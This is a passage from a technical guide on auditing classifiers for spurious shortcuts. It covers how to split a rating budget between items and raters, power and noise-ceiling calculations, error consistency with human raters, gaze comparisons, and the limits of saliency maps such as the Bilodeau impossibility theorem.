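With money for 600 ratings, an auditor could have one person rate each of 600 items, or ten people rate each of 60. Suppose the aim is to estimate an average, such as how far the classifier's answers are from the truth. Let V be the variance of true values between items and E the variance of a single rating's error. With N items and K independent ratings of each,

variance of the average = V / N + E / (N × K)

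If the total number of ratings, B = N × K, is fixed, this equals (K × V + E) / B, which is smallest when K is 1. This is because rating a new item reduces both parts, while rating the same item again reduces only the rating error.

The same holds for detecting a correlation, where the effective sample size is the number of items times the reliability of their average ratings. The table uses a reliability of 0.25 for a single rating, the figure given earlier for preferences between chatbot answers.

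| Ratings per item | Items | Standard error of the average | Effective items for a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.082 | 150 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.115 | 75 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.147 | 46 |

Data on emotion labels support the same conclusion. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget over many items worked better than concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. On one dataset, the first extra vote on an item improved the forecast by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the next by only 0.221.

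The case for one rating per item weakens if items themselves are expensive. If obtaining an item costs C times as much as rating it, the best number of ratings per item is

K = √(C × E / V)

At a reliability of 0.25, E / V is 3. If a film costs 12 times as much to obtain as to rate, the auditor should collect six ratings per film. For the yes/no verdicts above, if each rater independently errs 15% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 6% of the time. Using three raters instead of one lowers the number of films needed per group from 699 to about 407, but raises the number of ratings from 699 to 1,221.

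Repeated ratings are also worth collecting when the rating is a control variable. In the audit of the judge that ignores length, adding answers only made the false positive more certain. Averaging five independent ratings, each with a reliability of 0.6, would raise the reliability to 0.88 and cut the false coefficient from 0.40 to 0.15.

### Why some simulations favour up to 100 raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) recommended nearly the opposite in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They compared two models against human ratings, using simulations fitted to seven real datasets. For each item they drew K human ratings and K responses from each model. One model's responses came from the same distribution as the human ratings, while the other's average was shifted up or down by a random amount on each item. The main measure was the mean absolute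 error, which is the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating on each item, averaged over items.

For many measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. Even with 1,000 items, a significant difference in mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per item. With shifts of up to 0.1, the successful design with the fewest total ratings used 100 ratings per item in six of the seven datasets. It required 2,000 ratings of 20 comments for toxicity and 20,000 ratings of 200 tweets for offensiveness. The seventh dataset, on hate speech, needed only ten ratings per item, probably because the simulated ratings of each comment varied much less.

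The two recommendations differ because they concern different measurements. When an auditor estimates an average, ratings that are too high on some items offset ratings that are too low on others. Absolute errors have no sign, so noise on different items adds up instead of canceling.

Suppose people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1, and so do each model's responses. One model's average response matches people's average rating on every item. The other's is half a point too high on half the items and half a point too low on the rest. If we knew the true averages for every item, the models' mean absolute errors would differ by 0.5.

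| Ratings and responses per item | Expected difference in mean absolute error | Items for 80% power | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | about 1,990 | about 1,990 |
| 5 | 0.15 | about 112 | about 560 |
| 25 | 0.28 | about 10 | about 250 |

With one rating per item, both models appear to be more than a point off, and the real difference between them nearly disappears. If the second model were instead half a point too high on every item, the auditor could compare the models' average scores, and about 63 responses from each model would be enough, however they were divided among items.

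Part of the benefit in these simulations comes from averaging the models' responses rather than the human ratings. If both models in the example gave each item a fixed score, increasing the ratings per item from one to five would reduce the total only from about 171 to 141.

The best split between items and raters per item also depends on the measure. Homan and colleagues argue that if the measure counts the items on which each model is closer to the human average, it is better to add items than raters, because small changes in the averages seldom alter which model is closer. In their fitted datasets, this advantage was clear only for the largest shifts. An audit that compares accuracy with and without a tag estimates two averages, so it should usually spread its ratings over many films. An audit of whether a chatbot's scores match the range of opinion on each item needs many raters per item.

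### When the same raters judge many items

Homan and colleagues treated each item's ratings as if they came from new people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They built simulated datasets by resampling conversations and ratings from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations all rated for safety by the same 123 people. In one version they drew raters separately for each conversation, and in the other they drew one set of raters for all the conversations, so a strict rater stayed strict throughout.

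Keeping track of raters made the p-values larger. For mean absolute error, when 30% of one model's responses were altered, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100, while the total stayed at 1,000 ratings. When only 20% were altered, the total also rose, from 1,000 to 2,500. On a dataset of social media comments rated in batches, the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20 and the total rose from 500 to 1,000.

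These best values are rough. Above ten ratings per item, the researchers tried only widely spaced values up to 100, so the best value for DICES could be higher. The comments had only five raters each, so a simulated panel of 20 includes the same people several times. More raters did not always help. When the measure was accuracy against the most common rating, one rating per comment remained best even as the total rose from 500 to 2,500.

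### Reporting what an audit could not detect

After an audit is finished, researchers can still report the smallest difference it could have detected. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) did this in *It's Not What the Image Shows* for a test of irrelevant context. People and AI models decided whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was figurative in a given sentence. An image beside the sentence showed either the right reading or the wrong one, and they were told to ignore it. The researchers wanted to know whether misleading images reduced agreement among the human annotators.

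In one group of three annotators, pairwise agreement was 8 percentage points lower with misleading images (95% interval from 22 points lower to 6 points higher). The researchers calculated that the smallest difference they could detect with 50 items per condition was about 15 points, or 0.20 in Fleiss' kappa. They therefore called the result unresolved and did not conclude that people ignore the images.

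Even those limits understate the difference needed for reliable detection, because they are half the width of a 95% interval, and a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the difference would have to be about 21 points, or 0.29 in kappa. Detecting the observed 8-point difference would take more than 300 items per condition.

### Rare shortcuts

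The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows which feature to test. Often the first task is to notice it. If a spurious feature appears on a share p of films, the chance that n randomly chosen films include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / p

If 1% of films carry a mark, an auditor must inspect about 300 films to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that has it. If a fraction p of films carry the mark and a reviewer who sees it recognises it as suspicious only with probability s, the number needed rises to about 3 / (p × s). Deng's participants correctly identified about half of the edited photographs, and a reviewer who did equally well would need about 600 films to have the same chance of recognising the mark at least once.

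This assumes that each appearance gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the mark. But a reviewer who takes a mark for a normal part of an X-ray will probably do so every time. In an extreme case, half of reviewers recognise the mark at once and half never do, so the chance that one reviewer finds it stays at 50% however many X-rays they see. A second reviewer with different training would then help more than another 300 X-rays.

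Finding the mark takes far fewer films than measuring its effect. Distinguishing an accuracy of 80% from one of 70% requires about 130 films with the mark, even if films without it are practically unlimited. If 1% of films have the mark, the auditor would have to search about 13,000 to find that many, unless they can add the mark to ordinary films.

### Many candidate features

An auditor who screens many features will flag some that the model doesn't use as shortcuts. Suppose a model uses 50 of 1,000 candidate features as shortcuts. A screen with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 40 of the 50 shortcuts and 95 of the other 950 features, so only about 30% of the flagged features are shortcuts.

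Running an equally accurate second check on the 135 flagged features would leave 32 shortcuts and about 10 false flags, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would also discard eight real shortcuts, so the audit would miss 18 of the 50 in total. If both checks relied on people who misread the same features, most of the false flags would remain.

An auditor can reduce false flags caused by chance variation in a statistical test by setting a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below the original level. For 1,000 tests at the 5% level, each p-value must be below 0.00005. Comparing 80% and 70% accuracy with 80% power then requires 888 films per group instead of 291, about three times as many. But the correction does not reduce false flags from a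 reviewer who mistakes genuine features for spurious ones.

### A test for every word in a dataset

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show how to screen text data without asking anyone which words look suspicious. They assume that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" may be common in favourable film reviews, but can also appear in sarcastic ones. If there are k equally common labels, each should therefore accompany a given word 1/k of the time.

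For a word that occurs n times, let p̂ be the share of occurrences with a particular label and p₀ the expected share, 1/k. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

They applied this test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so p₀ is 1/3. If no word carried information about the label, testing about 28,000 words at the 1% level would still produce about 280 false positives for each label. With the Bonferroni correction, z must exceed about 4.96. A word that occurs 100 times is then significant if it appears with one label at least 57% of the time. The threshold falls to 36% for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

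Very many words crossed the significance threshold, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues show that this is expected if the people who write examples have even slight habits. With two labels, if a writer discards a share r of the examples that pair a word with one label, the other label's share of the word's remaining examples becomes 1 / (2 − r). For r = 0.1 that is 52.6%, an imbalance that is always detectable in a large enough dataset. Adding annotators reduces the effect of personal habits but not of shared ones.

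Random label errors make real associations between words and labels harder to detect. If annotators replace 15% of SNLI's labels with one of the other two at random, any difference between a label's frequency among examples containing a word and the 1/3 expected by chance shrinks to 77.5% of its original size. The test then needs about two thirds more occurrences of the word to detect the difference.

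A significant association between a word and a label is a property of the data, so the researchers also checked whether models had learned these associations. They took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. The probability it assigned to the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the label, for the 50 words with the strongest associations than for the 50 with the weakest. On RTE, a much smaller dataset of the same kind, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model may treat the words differently in full sentences.

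The main objection is that a word's correlation with the label doesn't show that the word is a shortcut. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even if changing the word would never change the label, and that the reverse can also happen. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, Eisenstein concludes that finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many words that correlate with the label also help to determine it. For example, deleting "not" from a review can turn a complaint into praise, so a model that ignored the word would perform worse.

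Gardner and colleagues have a similar case in their own data on whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. "Of" after "have" almost always goes with the noun, which they accept is a fact about English and not an artifact. They also grant that using the word "amazing" is sensible if the aim is only to classify reviews. The test is therefore best used to list candidates. It corrects for chance across thousands of words, but someone still has to judge which associations are spurious, and a further test is needed to establish which ones the model uses.

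### Using what earlier audits recorded about raters

An organisation that audits models regularly can learn how accurate each rater is. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity from past rounds in which experts checked some of the ratings, then uses these estimates to interpret the same raters' verdicts in a new round without expert labels. The method gives accurate raters more weight than a majority vote would, and corrects for raters who flag too much or too little.

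A further step adjusts for features that both rounds record, such as the prompts. If the new sample happens to contain more of the prompts that usually cause defects, the adjustment corrects for the imbalance. This reduces the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance is equivalent to doubling the number of items.

The method was tested on defects in AI-generated 3D objects. The experts' labels gave a defect rate of about 24%, while majority votes gave 11%. Correcting for rater accuracy gave 30%, and adding the second correction gave 29%. The majority vote varied least between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.019 against 0.070 for the first correction, but its estimate was far below the experts' rate. Its typical total error was therefore 0.131, compared with 0.093 after the first correction and 0.080 after both. The second correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.070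 to 0.064, about the same reduction as 20% more items would give.

Past data also help keep changes of raters from distorting comparisons between models. In the same company's data, two raters who had judged one model did not judge the next, so a change in the measured defect rate could reflect the change of raters. But the method assumes that raters are as accurate on the new model as on the old one, and that their mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is known. Neither assumption will hold if the new model's mistakes are more convincing.

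### Planning an audit

An auditor can plan a comparison in the following order. The figures are for the hand classifier.

1. Choose the smallest effect that would change the decision to use the model. Here it is a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%.
2. Decide whether the audit compares averages or measures closeness on each item. Averages call for more items, and closeness for more raters per item. If ratings serve as a control, make them reliable before adding items.
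3. Run a pilot in which an expert checks some of the raters' verdicts, on both tagged and untagged films. If raters err on 15 of 100 checked films, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, and the requirement from about 450 to 1,150 films per group. If no expert is available, measure agreement, but this won't reveal shared errors. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, calculated that 200 dialogues with five raters each would pin down a reliability of 0.6 to within about 0.06 either way.
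4. Calculate the sample size with the expected errors included. At an error rate of 15%, it is 699 films per group.
5. Correct for the number of features under test. With 20 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the requirement rises to about 1,330.
6. Multiply by the design effect. With two films per child and a correlation of 0.2, this gives about 1,600 films per group.
7. Compare the cost of films and ratings. If only 1,000 tagged films exist, three independent raters per film would reduce the requirement to about 930 per group, but raise the number of ratings from 1,600 to about 2,800.
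8. Mix tagged and untagged films in every rater's batch, hide the classifier's answers where the task allows, and record who gave each rating.
9. Simulate the whole audit with a planted effect and with none, using the pilot's error rates. This shows the power and the false positive rate of the analysis the auditor will actually run.
10. Fix the analysis before collecting the ratings. If the result is not significant, report the confidence interval and the smallest effect the audit had an 80% chance of detecting.

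## Comparing a model's errors and attention with people's

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular spurious feature can still compare the model's errors and attention with people's. If the hand classifier fails on the films that radiologists also find hard, it may be relying on the bones, as they do. If it fails on films they find easy, or its saliency maps are brightest where no radiologist looks, it may be using something else. But people's errors and eye movements are noisy, and a mismatch can have several causes besides a shortcut.

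### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. If two classifiers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong will be

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

As with any kappa, the score is the observed agreement minus this figure, divided by 1 minus this figure.

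Suppose a radiologist and the hand classifier each get 80 of 100 films right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4 films and both right on about 64, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they are instead both wrong on 12 films, they are both right on 72, so the observed agreement is 0.84 and error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Error consistency can reach 1 only if the classifier and the radiologist are equally accurate. If the classifier gets 5 of 100 films wrong and the radiologist gets those 5 and another 15 wrong, the observed agreement is 0.85, the expected agreement is 0.77, and error consistency is 0.35. The table gives the highest possible score against a radiologist who is right 80% of the time.

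| Classifier's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A very accurate classifier therefore looks unlike people, whatever it bases its answers on. The problem is also serious for a classifier with a shortcut, because it may make almost no errors on films from its own source.

Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with ten people on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system. They concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. They also call similar errors necessary but not sufficient for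 a similar strategy, so a high score would not have proved that people and networks use similar strategies.

Part of the agreement between networks may come simply from biases in their decisions. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the very high scores between networks to such biases. For example, two networks that both tend to answer "dog" when unsure will both be right on the difficult dogs and wrong on the difficult cats, even if they process the pictures differently.

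### How uncertain the scores are

For several years, researchers usually published error consistency without confidence intervals. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated them by bootstrapping. They drew as many items as the original test had, at random with replacement, recomputed the score, and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores forms the interval.

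To plan an experiment before collecting data, they also needed a way to simulate two classifiers with a given error consistency. In their model, the second classifier copies the first one's result on an item with some probability, and otherwise is right or wrong at random. They prove that if the two accuracies are equal, error consistency equals the probability of copying. A classifier that copied the radiologist's result on half the films and was right on a random 80% of the rest would be expected to get the score of 0.5 above.

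If the accuracies differ, the score is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. The factor is always 1 when people get half the items right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items of that difficulty when comparing models of different accuracy. This makes the score easier to interpret but does not remove the cap. A classifier with 95% accuracy can score at most 0.10 against people who are right half the time.

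In their simulations with a true score of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that earlier work had reported. The 100 films in the example would give an interval from about 0.29 to 0.71. Scores are even less certain when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because few items then carry any information. With few trials, scores are also too low on average, because any resample in which one classifier makes no errors gives a score of zero.

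Klein and colleagues then reanalysed Model-vs-Human, a benchmark in which 52 networks and usually four to six people per test classified images with 17 kinds of distortion. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. But each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the published ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order. The benchmark can therefore distinguish networks that match people well from those that match them poorly, but it can't detect most differences between similar networks.

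The remaining gap between people and networks may not be entirely due to strategy. Klein and colleagues point out that people's accuracies were closer to one another than to the networks', so the cap alone would lead us to expect higher scores between people.

They also examined Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. Brain-Score does not store the networks' individual answers, so they simulated the answers with the copying model, assuming accuracies in the middle of the possible range. A network trained to match images with captions came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

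They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per classifier and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. With 1,000 trials and a true score of 0.5, a standard approximation gives an interval about 0.12 wide at 75% accuracy and about 0.25 wide at 95%.

### The noise ceiling

An agreement score of 0.5 might be poor or excellent, depending on how noisy the human data are. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement any model could reach with the human data, given that noise. For a correlation with the average of several raters, the ceiling is the square root of that average's reliability. One can estimate it by splitting the raters in half, correlating the two halves' averages, applying the Spearman-Brown formula to get the reliability of the full panel's average, and taking the square root.

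Skipping any of these steps makes the ceiling too low and the model look better than it is. For example, the two halves of a panel might correlate at 0.50, while a model's scores correlate at 0.60 with the full panel's average.

| What the auditor takes as the maximum | Value | The model appears to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the halves | 0.50 | 120% |
| Reliability of the full panel | 0.67 | 90% |
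| Noise ceiling | 0.82 | 73% |

A model can correlate better with one group of people than another group does, because its predictions contain no sampling noise. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a language model ranked survey questions by how far ideological groups would differ in their answers. Its ranking correlated at 0.47 with that of a random half of the respondents, while the other half's ranking correlated at only 0.35. The model was still below the ceiling for agreement with half the respondents, which is about √0.35, or 0.59.

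Error consistency has the same problem. Suppose two radiologists use the same strategy, which fails on 10% of films, and each also misreads a random 10% of the rest. Their error consistency is only 0.47. A classifier that used this strategy without any random errors would score 0.64 against either of them. If the auditor took 0.47 as the ceiling, a classifier with a rather different strategy could reach it and pass as fully human-like.

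In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects and compared their errors with those of ten people. Error consistency between two people averaged 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four had an error consistency with people of at least 0.489, and the other 30 had a median of 78% of that value. Athreya and Malladi describe the four, all commercial models led by Claude Opus 4.6, as on a par with people. But if some human errors were slips, the true ceiling is higher than 0.489. The test also used far fewer images than the recommended 1,000.

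The standard formulas can also underestimate the ceiling even when an auditor applies them correctly. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, studied recordings of brain activity, which researchers use to test whether a network's internal activity resembles the brain's. They derived the values that four common estimators converge to and checked the results on simulated recordings with a known ceiling. The outcome depends on whether the repeated recordings share the same underlying response, as they nearly do when one person sees the same pictures again, or differ from person to person.

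| Estimator | Same underlying response | Different underlying responses |
|---|---|---|
| Split halves, with the Spearman-Brown formula | Correct for long recordings | Too low, but less so with more recordings |
| Variance between repeats, subtracted from the total | Correct for long recordings | Too low, but less so with more recordings |
| Each recording against the average of the others | Too low, but approaches the ceiling | Too low, however many recordings there are |
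| Each recording against the average of all, itself included | Usually too high, but approaches the ceiling | Too low once there are enough recordings (about eight in the simulations) |

A fifth method trains a model to predict one recording from the others. In principle, its estimate can reach the true ceiling, but the method needs so much data that the estimate is usually too low. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often appear to exceed ceilings estimated this way.

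The last column treats each person's own way of responding as something a model could predict, which is reasonable in brain research because scientists fit a separate model to each person. A classifier that produces one saliency map for everybody can't match each viewer's habits, so the lower figure may be the right one for that comparison. An auditor faces the same choice when deciding whether differences of opinion between raters count as error.

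When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound. For example, a correlation of 0.60 with a lower bound of 0.75 would be reported as "0.60 to 0.80".

Errors that people share, by contrast, raise the estimated ceiling, because every estimator counts them as signal. In the earlier example of raters with a shared bias, the estimated ceiling for ten raters is 0.95, but a model that predicted the true values exactly would correlate at only 0.78 with the average rating. A model would have to reproduce the raters' bias to reach the ceiling.

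### Gaze

Comparisons with gaze usually measure how well a map predicts where people look. A common unit is bits per fixation, where a fixation is a place where the eyes pause. A map that treats every location alike scores 0, and each additional bit means the map assigns twice the probability to people's actual fixations, on average.

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched pictures. One half of the human data predicted the other half at 1.97 bits per fixation. They then trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to name locations in the image as it reasoned. Some versions learned from reasoning written to follow human fixations, and a control version from fixations on other images.

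| Training | Accuracy | Match with gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between images | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Fixations as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 |

Shuffling the fixations removed almost all of the match with human gaze but left accuracy unchanged. The version that matched gaze best was much less accurate than the one trained without gaze. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the "no gaze" and "optional guide" versions both reached 68.8% accuracy, with gaze scores of 0.99 and 1.15. So a closer match with gaze doesn't imply better answers, although both scores rose during that stage, which used no gaze data. The measure covers only the locations that the model named, which may differ from those its answer depended on.

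A model's attention can also match people's for trivial reasons, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture and at other people. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a map that favoured the centre of every image reached 94% of the human upper bound when viewers had to describe a scene. A map that marked people reached 98% on a social task. Each map scored higher than every trained model on its task. The trained models predicted some gaze that the centre map missed, but less than their raw scores suggested.

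*How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) set out suitable lower and upper limits. The lower limit comes from fixations on all the other images, which capture habits such as looking at the centre. The upper limit predicts each viewer's fixations from those of all the other viewers of the same image. Without such limits, it is hard to interpret the correlation of 0.515 reported in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, 2026). They compared the gaze of ten people on 33 images with maps from GPT-4o, and their prompt told the model to predict human gaze and include a mild centre bias. The correlation therefore measures how well GPT-4o predicts where people look, and is little evidence of what the model itself relies on.

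The upper limit on gaze prediction, estimated from how well people's fixations predict one another's, has been hard to measure. Under an older method, the best model seemed to predict a viewer's fixations better than other viewers' fixations did on nearly all the datasets in *Raising the Ceiling* (2026). That method blurred every fixation by the same amount, which smeared out tight clusters. A better method raised the human score by about 0.15 to 0.4 bits per fixation, putting it back above the model's.

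Errors of that size could hide a shortcut. Suppose the hand classifier's saliency map puts 10% of its weight on the hospital tag, where no radiologist looks, and distributes the other 90% exactly as radiologists distribute their gaze. The map then gives each human fixation 0.9 times the probability that a perfect map would, so it scores only 0.15 bits per fixation below the perfect map. Even with half its weight on the tag, it would score just 1 bit per fixation lower.

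Noise in the gaze data also complicates claims that training has made a model's attention more like people's. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained an image classifier so that its attention maps came closer to human ones. The maps improved more than those of a control trained on shuffled gaze, and classification accuracy did not change. The gains were largest on images where viewers disagreed about where to look (the correlation between gain and viewers' consistency was −0.55).

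Knights's explanation is that the classifier already matched people fairly well where they agreed, so it had less room to improve. Knights argues against the alternative, that gaze training helps most with ambiguous images, because the gains were still positive at every level of agreement after dividing by the remaining room for improvement. But they could be positive at every level and still be larger for ambiguous images. The calculation also assumes that a perfect correlation was possible on every image, whereas the noise ceiling is lower where viewers disagree. The data came from mouse movements used as a stand-in for gaze, which adds further error.

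How Knights trained the classifier matters more to an auditor. One part of the training objective moved the attention maps closer to human gaze, and another penalised any change in the internal summary the classifier uses to pick its answer. The maps therefore became more human-like while the training kept the basis of the answers as constant as it could. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) similarly found that some components of models that completed sequences of symbols attended to the same place as people. Disabling components showed that a model can attend to that place without using the information there.

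### What a mismatch can show

Suppose two hand classifiers each fail on 20 of 100 films, and each has an error consistency of zero with the radiologist, meaning that it shares only as many errors with the radiologist as chance would produce. One relies on the tag and fails when the tag is misleading. The other measures the lengths of the bones, which the radiologist judges by their shape, and fails on children with unusual proportions. Only the first uses a shortcut, but error consistency doesn't distinguish them. In Athreya and Malladi's study, error consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, and the lowest value is not a reason to conclude that those two people were relying on spurious features.

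A model can match people closely and still rely on a shortcut. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, trained networks to predict how authentic people found AI-generated images. Several reached about 80% of the noise ceiling. But the networks built on VGG, an older design, did so mainly by tracking image quality, which people rated separately and which tends to correlate with authenticity. Likewise, a classifier that relies on the tag will have high error consistency with radiologists who let the tag influence their own age estimates.

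A low score is more useful for finding possible shortcuts. The auditor can collect the films that several radiologists got right and the classifier got wrong, and look for what those films have in common. Requiring several radiologists to be right removes films that one of them got right by luck. If misleading tags appear on 5% of all films but cause a quarter of the classifier's errors, they will appear on about a quarter of the collected films, provided that the classifier's errors are otherwise unrelated to the radiologists'. A reviewer could notice that in a few dozen films. The auditor would still have to change the tags to find out whether the classifier's answers depend on them.

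## Whether saliency maps contain evidence of a shortcut

A saliency map can fail an auditor in two ways. It may look much the same whether or not the classifier uses the tag, or it may differ in a way that readers overlook. Better readers can help only with the second problem, because they can't find information that the map doesn't contain. Researchers can study the first without readers, by planting a shortcut in some networks but not others and comparing the maps. Most of the controlled tests described here date from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards, so their numbers apply to that generation of networks.

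### How the main methods compute a map

These five methods appear most often in the tests:

- Gradient. This is the slope method described earlier, which measures the effect of a very small change in each pixel's brightness.
- SmoothGrad. The software adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients, which removes some of the speckle from the map.
- Integrated Gradients. The software starts from a baseline image, usually all black, and turns it gradually into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness.
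- SHAP. The software replaces groups of pixels with values from baseline images and records how much the class score changes when one pixel gets its real value back. The pixel's score is a weighted average of these changes over all possible groups, which in practice the software has to approximate.
- Guided Backpropagation. This is a gradient calculation that discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. Earlier studies found that methods of this kind produce nearly the same map whatever the network's higher layers have learned.

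The methods can disagree about whether the same classifier uses the tag at all. Let t be the brightness of the tag, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose the pre-puberty score rises by 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.3 and then stays level. On a film with t = 0.8, the gradient is zero, as if the classifier ignored the tag. Integrated Gradients gives the tag a score of 1, the full amount it adds to the pre-puberty score compared with a black patch.

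### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which might seem safer for this reason, can both be useless for a different question. They treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. For the tag, the null hypothesis is that the classifier's score stays the same when the tag's brightness changes a little, and the alternative is that the score changes by at least some set amount. The map gives each feature a number called its attribution, and the test can be any rule that turns the whole map into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

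They judge each rule by the model on which it does worst. A rule's specificity is its lowest probability of clearing a model among all models that do not respond to the feature, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of flagging a model among all those that do.

The theorem covers every method that satisfies two axioms:

- Completeness. The attributions of all the features add up to the model's score for the image minus its average score for the baseline.
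- Linearity. If the model's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP satisfies both, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range in which the auditor is testing the feature. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but linear models do not, and their attributions are correct.

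Under these assumptions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A rule that ignores the map and flags a random 30% of models has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so it already reaches the limit. Without further assumptions, an auditor can't show that reading the map is better than guessing.

Two simple classifiers illustrate the proof. Each classifier's score is the sum of separate contributions from the bones and the tag, and the bones' contribution is the same in both classifiers. The table gives the tag's contribution at different levels of brightness.

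| Brightness of the tag | Contribution in classifier A | Contribution in classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 (the film under test) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The two axioms make the tag's attribution equal to its contribution on the film minus its contribution at the baseline. This difference is zero for both classifiers, although A ignores the tag and B responds strongly to any small change in it. Their maps are identical, so a rule that has a 90% chance of clearing A has the same chance of clearing B, and its sensitivity is at most 10%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that adjusting a model's behaviour far from the image can likewise give it any chosen attribution, whatever its behaviour near the image.

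### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces a classifier like B. It also concerns small changes to the feature, while an auditor usually wants to know what happens when the tag is removed. The zero attribution for classifier B is correct for removal, because replacing the tag on this film with a black patch would not change the score.

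Integrated Gradients can measure exactly how much removing the tag changes the classifier's output. If the baseline is the same film without its tag, every other pixel is unchanged and scores zero, so by completeness the scores of the tag's pixels add up to that change. But the auditor has to know about the tag to create that baseline, and could get the same number by running the classifier on both films.

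With the usual black baseline, the guarantee no longer holds when features interact. Suppose the classifier multiplies a bone score by a tag score, and both equal 1 on this film. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each, but removing the tag alone would lower the output by 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They took simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and checked whether the attribution at x = 1 had the same sign as the model's slope there. With a suitable baseline that averages zero, the signs differed for 25% to 50% of the models.

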